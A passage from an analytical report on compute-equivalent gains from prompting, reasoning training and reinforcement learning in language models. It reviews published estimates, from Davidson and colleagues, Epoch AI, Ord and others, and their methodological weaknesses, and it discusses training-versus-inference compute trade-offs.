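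The estimates for chain-of-thought prompting fell when Davidson and colleagues repeated them with newer data. They used scores that Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic had published in 2023 for models on eight tests, with and without chain-of-thought prompting. From the models with 52 and 175 billion parameters, Davidson and colleagues estimated compute-equivalent gains between 1.2 and 2 on seven of the tests, far below the 9 or more estimated from PaLM.

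They give two reasons for the drop. One is that the larger PaLM models were undertrained. All three PaLM models were trained on 780 billion tokens, which is 13 tokens per parameter for the middle model and 1.4 for the largest, while the common ratio is 20. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 was trained on only 1.7 tokens per parameter, so the same problem affects the figures for few-shot prompting, the verifier and InstructGPT.

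The other reason is that most of the newer tests were not mathematical, and chain-of-thought prompting helps most with mathematics and symbolic problems. The exception was AQuA, a set of algebra questions. The prompting raised the larger model's score on AQuA by more than 10 points, but without it the larger model did worse than the smaller one, which produced the meaningless gain of 0.05. The second set of estimates therefore has no usable figure for the kind of task on which the first set was highest, and it can't show how much of the drop came from better training.

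Comparing models from different families adds another source of error. Orca's gain of 10 depends on the training compute of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had not published. Davidson and colleagues assumed it was more than GPT-3's and less than a tenth of GPT-4's. This put it between 4 and 24 times Orca's, and they used the geometric midpoint. Even with the right figure, the ratio would combine the effect of fine-tuning with the effects of every difference in design and training data between Meta's base model and OpenAI's. Toolformer's figures have the same weakness, because its base model belongs to neither the GPT-3 nor the OPT series.

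### Selection in the published results

Authors can make a technique look good through their choice of baseline as well as their choice of tests. The coding-puzzle estimate, for example, compares a model fine-tuned on puzzles whose solutions had passed a check to a model with no fine-tuning for coding. In a separate experiment in the same paper, fine-tuning on unchecked solutions raised a model's score from 7.5 to 21.5 percent, almost half the improvement from fine-tuning on checked ones, which raised it to 38.2 percent.

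A stronger baseline can remove a gain completely. A diffusion language model fills in blanks instead of writing from left to right, and *LogicDiff* (2026) describes a way to choose the order in which it fills them. With no examples in the prompt, the method raised the score on GSM8K from 22.0 to 60.7 percent. With eight worked examples and a longer limit on the answer, which is the standard way to test that model, the score was 70.0 percent with or without the method.

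Authors can also try many variants of a technique and report only the best. The paper that introduced "emotion prompting", which adds sentences such as "This is very important to my career" to a question, reported a relative improvement of 115 percent. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, point out that this figure was for the most effective of eleven sentences. The average improvement over all eleven, on the same group of tasks, was 4.4 percent.

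Vaugrante and colleagues then tested this and four other published prompting effects on six models, using 150 hand-checked problems from each of five benchmarks. The only prompt that made a significant overall difference was asking the model to read the question twice, and it did so only for the two Llama 3 models. Telling a model to think step by step changed accuracy by 0 percent on average, whereas the original paper reported a 36 percent improvement. However, the models were newer, and some wrote out their reasoning without being told to.

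Davidson and colleagues know about most of these problems and have little confidence in any single estimate. They argue that many uncertain estimates can still be informative together, and that further experiments could identify the most misleading ones. In their view, the combined estimates show that cheap techniques can improve a model as much as 10 to 100 times more pretraining compute would.

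Averaging over fourteen techniques reduces errors that point in different directions, but it doesn't remove the upward bias from undertrained baselines and tests that favor the techniques. Many of the figures are lower bounds, which biases the average somewhat downward. The survey is good evidence that techniques using a few percent of pretraining compute or less could improve performance on the tasks they were made for as much as several times the training compute would. It is much weaker evidence for a typical gain of 20 than for one of 5, and it doesn't estimate gains in general performance.

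### What prompting adds to models that already reason

Developers now train models to reason before they answer, so prompting improves their accuracy less. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, measured how much it still helps by running eight prompting techniques on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, with the same questions and the same rules for reading the answers. On eight models running without built-in reasoning, five prompts that called for reasoning raised average accuracy by 3.9 to 4.7 points over a request for the answer alone. The five did not differ significantly, although some were much more elaborate than others. On four open-weight models with reasoning switched on, none of the five changed accuracy by more than about half a point. A technique in which the model first writes its own background document lowered accuracy by 3 points.

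GPT-5.4 gained 12.7 points from turning on its built-in reasoning, more than from any prompt, but Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 2.1. Preet and colleagues' finding that the techniques had no effect is based on four open-weight models and one question format. They did not test commercial reasoning models like these.

Small scoring choices can outweigh the effects under study. One technique has the model write practice questions with answers before it answers the real one. When Preet and colleagues counted the first answer in the model's output instead of the last, the technique's score changed by more than 30 points. Results also conflict between studies. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports consistent improvements from giving a model the same prompt twice, while Preet and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy by about a point on models without reasoning.

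Models asked for only the answer may reason anyway. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that in 16 of 20 published comparisons nothing stopped the model from reasoning in the supposedly direct answer. They tested 29 open-weight models with two baselines. In one, they asked for the final answer without any working. In the other, they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and cut the model off after at most 16 tokens. When asked for only the answer to a mathematics problem, the models went past 16 tokens 43 percent of the time, and most of those long answers contained reasoning.

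The most accurate model they tested was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, with its reasoning mode off. On competition mathematics, chain-of-thought prompting added 2.7 points over the requested answers and 16.0 over the forced ones. If plain models gained 10 points per tenfold increase in compute (an invented slope), these would be compute-equivalent gains of 1.9 and 40. Both measurements are correct. The comparison with requested answers shows what a user would gain by changing the prompt. The comparison with forced answers comes closer to showing what written reasoning contributes, although cutting a model off can affect it in other ways too.

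OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer let users switch off reasoning in their flagship models. An evaluator who wants a version without reasoning has to create one, and the compute-equivalent gain will depend on the method used. The PaLM experiments had a more reliable baseline, because the prompts for direct answers included examples that gave only the answer. Ariel and colleagues found that such examples reduced the share of long answers on GSM8K from 44 to 4 percent.

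This also helps explain why few-shot prompting can now lower scores. On GSM8K, five examples with bare answers lowered scores by an average of 5.7 points compared with the requested baseline, because they stopped many models from reasoning. Compared with the forced baseline, where the models could not reason anyway, the same examples raised scores by 2.9 points. On *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, three examples made most models better at question answering and summarisation but notably worse at mathematics and science, probably because the examples contained no reasoning.

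Worked examples that show full reasoning can also lower a model's accuracy. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three models from 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GSM8K. Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, solved 83.8 percent of the problems when given only the question, and at most 74.2 percent with worked examples from the dataset. For Llama 3.1, a general model, worked examples raised the score from 67.3 to about 80 percent. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that a model that can already reason loses some accuracy when it imitates someone else's style. They add that developers who still use such examples as the baseline will overstate the gains from new methods. The drop also occurs in models that weren't trained specifically for mathematics. *TEMPER* (2026) reports that a set of open models averaged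 74.9 percent on GSM8K with worked examples and 80.9 percent without. In *Absurd World* (2026), examples lowered the score of DeepSeek-R1, a model with reasoning training, from 100 percent to between 88 and 98 percent on puzzles about altered versions of everyday situations.

Examples still help when it is hard to tell what the user wants. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), where models sort texts into categories, four examples typically improved GPT-5.2 by 1 to 3 percent and often improved the much smaller Qwen3-8B by more than 10 percent. In coding, results differ by model developer. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) found that GPT-4o either gained less from structured prompts than GPT-3.5 or lost accuracy, while the newer of two Qwen models still gained substantially from examples. Telling a model to act as an expert does little.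 Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* describes tests of six models on graduate-level questions, in which expert roles brought no consistent improvement and sometimes made the answers worse.

### Which of the old figures still apply

The gains of 26 for few-shot prompting and 9 for chain-of-thought prompting describe models from 2020 to 2022 that had little or no training in following instructions or reasoning. For a model with reasoning training, the best current estimate is that the same prompts add almost nothing on reasoning tests, which is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1. Including examples in the prompt can lower the gain below 1. None of the recent studies converts its results into compute, but a score change of zero corresponds to a gain of 1 without a baseline curve.

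Written reasoning still matters a great deal, as the 16 points for Qwen4-Max show. Developers now train models to do it, so it is already part of the model before a user adds a prompt. Models now also come with instruction training. The 3,900 for InstructGPT reflects how much raters preferred an assistant to a raw text predictor, and instruction training can't produce that gain again in a model that is already an assistant.

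The figures for tools and retrieval have aged differently, because pretraining can't teach a model about events after its training data ends. Tools should still produce large gains on tasks where they supply something the model lacks, and none on other tasks. The multiples depend on how poorly GPT-3 did at arithmetic and factual recall, so a current model would need a new baseline. The verifier would need one too, because its compute-equivalent gain of 26 is measured against a fine-tuned GPT-3 model that submitted a single answer to each problem.

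## How much pretraining compute reasoning training is worth

Prompting current models to reason adds little because developers now train them to do so. That training makes a model both reason better and write much more before it answers. The estimates below differ mainly in how they account for the extra writing and the compute used for the training.

### How training on checkable problems changes a chain of thought

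Reinforcement learning for reasoning repeats one loop thousands of times, usually after some fine-tuning on worked solutions. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical version:

1. The model receives a batch of 48 mathematics problems and writes 16 attempts at each, with up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning before the answer.
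2. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a reward, for instance 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. For each problem, the program subtracts the average reward of the 16 attempts. If 4 are right, the average is 0.25, so a right attempt scores 0.75 and a wrong one −0.25.
4. The program adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in attempts with positive scores become more likely and those in attempts with negative scores less likely.
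5. The adjusted model starts on the next batch.

Nobody grades the reasoning itself, but useful habits spread because they appear more often in right attempts than in wrong ones. If all 16 attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one method, in which an agent deletes a feature from a working program, the model has to rebuild it, and the program's own tests supply the reward. Attempts at such tasks can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a single reward at the end gives little indication of which decision helped.

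Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, looked at what changes in the reasoning. They took a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics and collected 16 answers from each version to 240 questions. A language model summarised the strategy behind each answer. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding question, the original model used three approaches, and the trained model used the same efficient one, a binary search, all 16 times. But 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers followed a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to that question. (Sixteen answers are too few to show that the original model could never have produced it.)

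### Epoch AI's estimate

In August 2025, Epoch AI used a sigmoid baseline curve to estimate how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match OpenAI's first reasoning models. It estimated that matching o1 at its high setting on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, would have taken about 9 times GPT-4o's training compute.

Epoch AI did the same for other reasoning models, including o3, and for two mathematics benchmarks, MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME competition. The compute-equivalent gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of around 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20 percent more training compute than GPT-4o.

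The estimate depends on which plain model each reasoning model was built on, and OpenAI has not published that. Epoch AI considers the pairing of GPT-4o with o3 the most speculative, because OpenAI may have built o3 on the newer GPT-4.1, in which case part of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 came before any reasoning training. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o as their base, which would support the pairing. Comparing DeepSeek's open models is also imperfect, because DeepSeek had distilled an earlier version of its reasoning model R1 into the plain model V3, so V3 already reflected some reasoning training.

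There are also few models on each curve, and some may have seen the test questions in training. Even GPT-4o's compute is uncertain, because the figure in Epoch AI's data on model trends, $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, was inferred from benchmark scores. If the gain was calculated from that figure, benchmark scores were plotted against compute that was itself partly based on benchmark scores. The curve also counts progress in pretraining methods as an effect of compute, which makes the gain too low. Epoch AI considers the estimates highly uncertain but fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on at least some benchmarks. The data support a range of "several times to several tens of times" much better than they support a single figure of 10.

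### Better reasoning or longer reasoning

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without "extended thinking", a long stretch of reasoning before the answer. Epoch AI used this to try to split the gain between reasoning training and longer reasoning. It assumed that Claude 3.7 was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which is plausible because Anthropic called Claude 3.7 an upgraded version of that model. If so, the gain from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 without extended thinking comes from the training, and the further gain from switching extended thinking on comes from the longer reasoning. The two contributed about equally. Because gains multiply, splitting a total gain of 10 equally gives a factor of about 3.2 for each.

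However, Claude 3.7 writes 2 to 3 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 even with extended thinking off. Turning extended thinking on multiplies the output by another 10 to 20. So part of the half that Epoch AI attributes to training also comes from longer answers.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* corrects the same data for length by plotting score against the number of tokens. Claude 3.5 lies only slightly below the line through the different settings of Claude 3.7, so at equal length the training raises the score modestly. Most of the improvement comes from chains of thought about 30 times as long, which the user pays for with every question.

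Both divisions leave out the interaction between the training and the longer chain of thought. A chain of thought 30 times as long is worth writing because the model was trained to reason, and Claude 3.5 would not have produced the same scores with the same allowance of tokens. Ord's division is the better guide to what the improvement costs to use. The total is more informative than either part about what a developer gains by training a model to reason.

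### Which tests improve

Epoch AI also compared the average scores of reasoning and non-reasoning models on all the benchmarks it tracks. Reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10 percent of the benchmarks, but scored more than 5 points higher on most of the others. The gains were largest in mathematics, where reasoning models scored far above the trend for other models on the mock AIME. They were smallest on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photo was taken, and on a creative writing benchmark.

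One explanation is that a program can check a mathematical answer but not a short story, and that developers have worked harder on mathematics. Epoch AI thinks this is roughly right, with exceptions. On AidanBench, which tests creative answers to open questions, o1 beat GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model that has a reputation for good writing and was probably trained with more compute. A larger problem is that most benchmarks use closed questions with checkable answers, because those are the easiest to score, so the share of real work that benefits could be well below 90 percent.

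Training a model on one subject does not reliably make it better at others. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse.

Epoch AI's capability index allows a rough calculation over more benchmarks. In the version that Epoch AI used for its study of trends, GPT-4o scores 129.8 and o1 scores 142.3. The Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families provide two baselines, since Meta trained the models within each family on about the same amount of text. The largest Llama 2 model took ten times the compute of the smallest and scores 19 points higher. The largest Llama 3.1 model took about 50 times the compute of the smallest but scores only 12 points higher, or about 7 points per tenfold increase. The 12.5-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 therefore corresponds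 to 4.5 times the training compute on the Llama 2 baseline and 54 times on the Llama 3.1 baseline. The small models' scores are uncertain by ten points or more, so this calculation does not narrow Epoch AI's range, but it suggests that the range is not specific to three benchmarks.

### Returns to more reinforcement learning

These estimates are for models trained with little reinforcement learning. Ord is mainly concerned with what happens when developers apply more, and his evidence comes from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. They show accuracy on the AIME rising with reinforcement-learning compute and with the compute spent on each answer. A hundredfold increase in compute per answer raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent, while the same increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take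 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. This fits OpenAI's training curve for o3, where accuracy rose from 26 to 88 percent as training compute grew by a factor of 10,000.

Ord then uses earlier estimates that 1,000 times the compute per answer is worth about 100 times the pretraining. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as compute per answer does, so matching 100 times the pretraining would take 1,000,000 times the reinforcement learning. In the terms used here, multiplying reinforcement-learning compute by $x$ would have a compute-equivalent gain of

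$$x^{1/3}$$

In Ord's analysis, ten times as much reinforcement learning is worth 2.2 times as much pretraining, and 10,000 times as much is worth about 22 times. The second figure is within Epoch AI's range, so the two analyses disagree less about the size of the gain than their tone suggests. Ord argues that the early increases took little compute only because they started from almost nothing. He attributes the poor returns to how little a model learns from a single reward, which he says provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as predicting text.

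Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains come largely through longer outputs but has doubts about the exponent. OpenAI removed the numbers from the axes of the original graph, there are few points on it, and better methods can change the slope. There is good evidence for that last objection. In experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, Khatri and colleagues found that the share of problems solved, $R$, follows a sigmoid in reinforcement-learning compute $C$:

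$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute that produces half the possible improvement, and $B$ is the steepness of the curve. With $B$ near 2, as in their best method, a ninefold increase in compute takes a model from 10 to 90 percent of the possible improvement. More compute after that adds very little. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run and accurately predicted the score at 100,000.

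The ceiling depended on the method. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, and longer chains of thought also raised it. A larger model had a higher ceiling too, and passed a smaller model's final score using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A slope taken from o1 and o3 therefore describes the methods and problems OpenAI used in 2024 and 2025, and may not hold for later models.

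A straight line and a sigmoid are hard to tell apart until performance nears its ceiling. Cheng and colleagues found that both fitted the early part of two training runs almost equally well, then continued the runs to almost twice the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off, as the sigmoid predicted. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Google DeepMind's Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents on two video games and measured performance with Elo, the chess rating system, instead of the games' own points. Elo ratings rose by about 240 in one game and 224 in the other for each tenfold increase in compute, steadily enough to predict the results of much larger runs. But in one of the games, the best model size did not increase smoothly with compute, and they argue that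 there is no reason to expect a scaling law for every task.

The benefit also depends on the pretraining. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess so they could repeat the whole training process many times. They pretrained models with up to a billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then rewarded them for solving chess puzzles. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models that had seen more games improved faster during it. A language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, says that reducing the pretraining loss of Cursor's much larger coding model also improved the results of reinforcement learning.

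Shen and colleagues also looked for the best share of a fixed budget to spend on reinforcement learning. For their 20-million-parameter model, this share rose from 5 to 32 percent as the budget grew. When they extrapolated to other model sizes, it ranged from about 20 to 28 percent.

### When the training is no longer nearly free

A compute-equivalent gain leaves out the cost of the enhancement. That hardly matters for a prompt, or for an addition of 1 percent. If reinforcement learning takes $r$ times as much compute as pretraining did, a fairer comparison is with a plain model that received the whole budget:

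$$\text{net gain} = \frac{\text{gain}}{1 + r}$$

The correction to Epoch AI's estimate is small. Even 20 percent more compute only reduces a gain of 9 to 7.5. The correction grows quickly as $r$ increases, although the gain grows too. Suppose the gain is 10 when $r$ is 0.1 and increases with the cube root of reinforcement-learning compute, as Ord's figures imply.

| Reinforcement learning relative to pretraining | Gain | Net gain |
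|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 11.4 |
| 1 | 22 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 46 | 4.2 |

The ordinary gain keeps rising, while the net gain peaks when reinforcement learning takes a third of the total compute. Beyond that share, the developer would do better to put more of the budget into pretraining. A third is close to the best shares that Shen and colleagues found in chess, though this may be a coincidence because the two results come from very different models. A better training method would move the peak. The ordinary gain can't be used to locate the peak, and a forecast that multiplies that gain by a growing compute budget counts reinforcement learning twice, once as part of the budget and once as an improvement on top of it.

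Counting FLOP also understates how much chip time reinforcement learning takes. Much of that time goes to generating attempts one token at a time, which uses the hardware inefficiently. Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning runs at 5 to 20 percent of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15 to 35 percent for pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, a FLOP of reinforcement learning takes twice as much chip time as a FLOP of pretraining.

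### How much compute now goes into post-training

In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that all developers were spending only a small amount on reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning compute of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released that month, at 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute. Ord uses 1 percent for o1 and 10 percent for o3 as illustrations. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart in which Grok 4's reinforcement learning took as much compute as its pretraining. Epoch AI treats that ratio as an upper limit and 10 percent as a lower limit.

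The highest figures are for Cursor's models. Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company used 20 times as much reinforcement learning as for its previous model, so that post-training used more compute than pretraining. For Composer 2.5, Digital Applied (2026) cites a DataCamp estimate that about 85 percent of all compute went to Cursor's own work. Cursor's announcement of the model does not give that number, and the company's work also includes further pretraining.

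| Model | Date | Compute relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 2024 | about 1% | Ord's illustration |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | 3.75% | GPU-hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 10% | Assumption by Ord and Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 10 to 100% | Epoch AI's range |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | above 100% | Cursor's disclosure |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | about 570% | DataCamp's estimate |

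Cursor starts from an open model that another company has already paid to pretrain (for Composer 2.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5), so it can sensibly devote a far larger share of compute to post-training than would suit a developer who pays for both stages. The newsletter Signal to Noise claimed in early 2026 that post-training takes 80 percent of the compute for frontier models in general, but the leading developers do not publish the breakdown needed to confirm this. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, but that total does not show how the compute was divided.

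Reasoning training clearly requires more resources than it used to, though how much more is unclear. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, compares its position to that of pretraining at the start of 2023, when the resources required began to put pretraining out of reach for most researchers. The original measure was motivated by cheap enhancements that many people could afford, and reasoning training at the frontier is no longer one of them.

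### The faster rise in capability since 2024

Progress on Epoch AI's capability index also sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best score at each date from late 2021 to the end of 2025. The slope rose from about 8 points a year to about 15, and the 90 percent interval for the ratio of the two slopes is 1.3 to 3.1.

The best estimate for the date of the change is April 2024, and the interval ends in August. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September. Reasoning training could still be the cause, because the method requires the two lines to meet, and a sudden jump in September would pull the meeting point to an earlier date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a jump when it allowed separate lines for reasoning and other models. Reasoning models started higher and then improved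 2 to 3 times as fast.

The same pattern appeared in two other measures, one of mathematics and one of the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete. It did not appear in WeirdML, where models have five attempts at an unusual machine-learning task and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed reinforcement learning at such tasks. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

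The faster pace has continued. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives the leading score in September 2026 as 166, for GPT-6 Astra. The best score in November 2025 was 154, so the index has risen by about 14 points a year if the scale has stayed the same. Ord expected one or two more jumps from low-compute reinforcement learning and then much slower returns, but the index shows no slowdown so far. This is weak evidence against his prediction, because better pretraining may account for part of the rise. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has fixed its earlier problems with pretraining.

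On the two Llama baselines, the extra 7 points a year since 2024 are worth 2.4 to 10 times more pretraining compute each year. Not all of that gain can be attributed to reasoning training, because computation per answer rose over the same months. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, attributes the faster progress mainly to long chains of thought that models learned to write through reinforcement learning.

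## Trading computation during training for computation during use

Long chains of thought are one of several ways to improve a model's answers by using more computation per answer, called inference compute. A developer can often reach the same score with a large training run and short answers, or with a smaller run and more inference compute per answer. On a graph with training compute on one axis and inference compute per answer on the other, the combinations that reach a given score form a curve, and its slope is the exchange rate between the two.

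Suppose a model trained with compute $C$ needs an amount $q$ of inference per answer to reach some score, and a model trained with $C/10$ needs

$$q \times 10^{\varepsilon}$$

The exchange rate $\varepsilon$ is the number of tenfold increases in inference compute that make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs ten times as much inference compute to perform as well, and if $\varepsilon$ is 1.5, it needs about 32 times as much. The rate is constant only over part of the tradeoff curve. According to Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many*, training and inference compute can replace each other only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude. Beyond that range, adding more of one hardly makes up for having less of the other.

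The rate also depends on whether one counts tokens or operations. A model performs about $2N$ operations for each token it writes, where $N$ is its number of parameters, so a smaller model uses fewer operations per token. Training compute is $C \approx 6ND$, where $D$ is the number of training tokens. In compute-optimal training, $N$ and $D$ grow in proportion, so model size grows with the square root of compute. A tenth of the training compute therefore gives a model about 3.2 times smaller. If that model needs 15 times as many tokens as the larger one, it performs only about 4.7 times as many operations.

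### How extra computation improves an answer

Longer reasoning helps because a model can use each intermediate result in the next step and correct its mistakes. How much it helps depends on the model's reasoning training.

Repeated sampling relies on chance. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ in one attempt, the probability that at least one of $n$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

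If each attempt has a chance $p$ of 1 percent of solving a problem, at least one attempt succeeds about 10 percent of the time with ten attempts, 63 percent of the time with 100, and almost always with 1,000. The system still needs a checker, such as a set of tests for a program, to pick out the attempt that worked. On a benchmark, each tenfold increase in attempts brings within reach problems with a tenth of the success rate per attempt. If about as many problems have success rates near 1 in 1,000 as near 1 in 100, the score rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of attempts.

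Majority voting needs no checker, but its accuracy has a ceiling. If the right answer turns up in 30 percent of attempts and no wrong answer turns up in more than 20 percent, a large enough vote will almost always select the right one. If a wrong answer is more common than the right one, adding attempts makes the vote more likely to select a wrong answer.

Search applies a checker to unfinished answers. A program has the model write several possible next steps, scores them, continues from the best ones and repeats. If the scores are good, this wastes less computation on attempts that have already gone wrong.

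### Evidence from 2021 to 2024

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gave an early measurement of this trade. Jones trained about 200 small networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The networks learned with AlphaZero, a method in which a program plays against itself and looks ahead through a tree of possible moves. Jones varied both the amount of training and the size of the tree, from 1 to 512 positions. On a 9-by-9 board, a network trained with ten times more compute needed about 15 times less compute during play to reach the same playing strength, an exchange rate of about 1.2 on a logarithmic scale. The trade ended when the tree had shrunk to a single position, since no search was left to remove. In the other direction, a given network's playing strength levelled off as the tree grew.

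Jones was surprised by how easily computation during training could be exchanged for computation during use. He suggested that search can substitute for training because search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all positions.

AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for writing programs, showed a similar trade in language models. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that the system wrote up to a million programs for each contest problem. It discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement, which removed more than 99 percent, then grouped the rest by how they behaved on further inputs and submitted at most ten. Without the grouping step, the largest model solved 16.9 percent of one set of problems with 1,000 samples per problem and 31.8 percent with a million, a gain of about 5 percentage points for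 each tenfold increase in samples.

Davidson and colleagues used these results to estimate a compute-equivalent gain. An AlphaCode model with 300 million parameters and a million samples outperformed one with 9 billion parameters and 1,000 samples. The larger model took about 100 times as much compute to train, so multiplying the samples by 1,000 gave a gain of more than 100. Measured in samples, the exchange rate is at most 1.5. If computation per sample is proportional to model size, the smaller model needs about a thirtieth as much for each sample, so its million samples took about 33 times as much computation as the larger model's 1,000.

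AlphaCode's larger models also improved more with each tenfold increase in samples. With enough samples, the 300-million-parameter model could match a larger model that used few, but increasing both to a million samples would widen the gap between them.

In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson compared five techniques, including tree search, repeated sampling and chain-of-thought prompting. Their rule of thumb, which Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats, is that each technique can cut either training or inference compute by about a factor of ten while increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. They thought combining techniques might extend the saving to a factor of 100 or 1,000.

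They made an exception for tasks where answers are easy to check and failures do no harm, such as writing a program that has to pass automatic tests. For these tasks, they estimated that a million times more inference could replace 1,000 times more training. That is two orders of magnitude of inference for each order of magnitude of training, a worse rate than Jones found, but the trade continues over a much longer range. Ord draws on both works in the Forethought essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* and estimates that ten times more inference is worth 3 to 10 times more pretraining.

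Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, asked whether a developer with a fixed budget should train a larger model or let a smaller one work longer on each answer. They gave a version of Google's PaLM 2 extra compute at inference on competition mathematics and compared it with a model about 14 times larger that answered each question once.

Training a model with $M$ times the parameters on the same text multiplies the compute for both training and use by $M$. For the same total, the smaller model can multiply its inference compute by

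$$M + 3\,\frac{D_{\text{pretrain}}}{D_{\text{inference}}}\,(M-1)$$

where the two $D$s are the numbers of tokens the model reads in pretraining and would write in use without the extra inference. The 3 is there because training takes six operations per parameter and token, and use takes two. If the model will write 0.16 tokens for every token of pretraining, the smaller model can use about 258 times as much inference per answer. If it will write 22, the figure falls to 16.

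Extra inference generally did better than the larger model on easy and medium questions, or when the model would write relatively few tokens. The larger model usually did better on hard questions, or when the model would write many tokens. No method made much progress on the hardest fifth of the questions. Snell and colleagues concluded that training and inference compute are not exchangeable one for one.

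The comparison favoured the smaller model in some ways. The larger model was given no extra computation during use and no extra training text, so it was probably weaker than its training compute would allow. Snell and colleagues also left out the computation used to sort the questions by difficulty, for which they took 2,048 samples per question.

### Inference-scaling curves for newer models

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters, using search, outperformed one with 405 billion on 500 competition mathematics problems. The best method depended heavily on the model, the program that scored its steps and the difficulty of the problem. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared well-known methods under identical conditions on eight open models and found that none was always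 best. With the best method at each compute budget, scores still rose as the budget grew.

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) used published results to estimate an exchange rate for the period since reasoning models appeared. He grouped models by training compute and number of tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. On GPQA Diamond, models trained with about $10^{25}$ FLOP reached 70 percent with 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about $10^{24}$ FLOP needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. That is an exchange rate of 1.2 orders of magnitude of tokens per order of magnitude of training compute. Ruiloba Portilla gives the rate as 1.4, but that would require 25 times as many tokens. The estimate is rough because the groups mix developers and release dates, and models with more pretraining may also have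 had better post-training.

OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, allow a cleaner comparison because they came out on the same day. The larger one took 9 times as much compute to train and scored higher at every level of reasoning effort. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each additional token raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more per token. The exchange rate between training compute and compute during use therefore depends on the task, even for a single pair of models.

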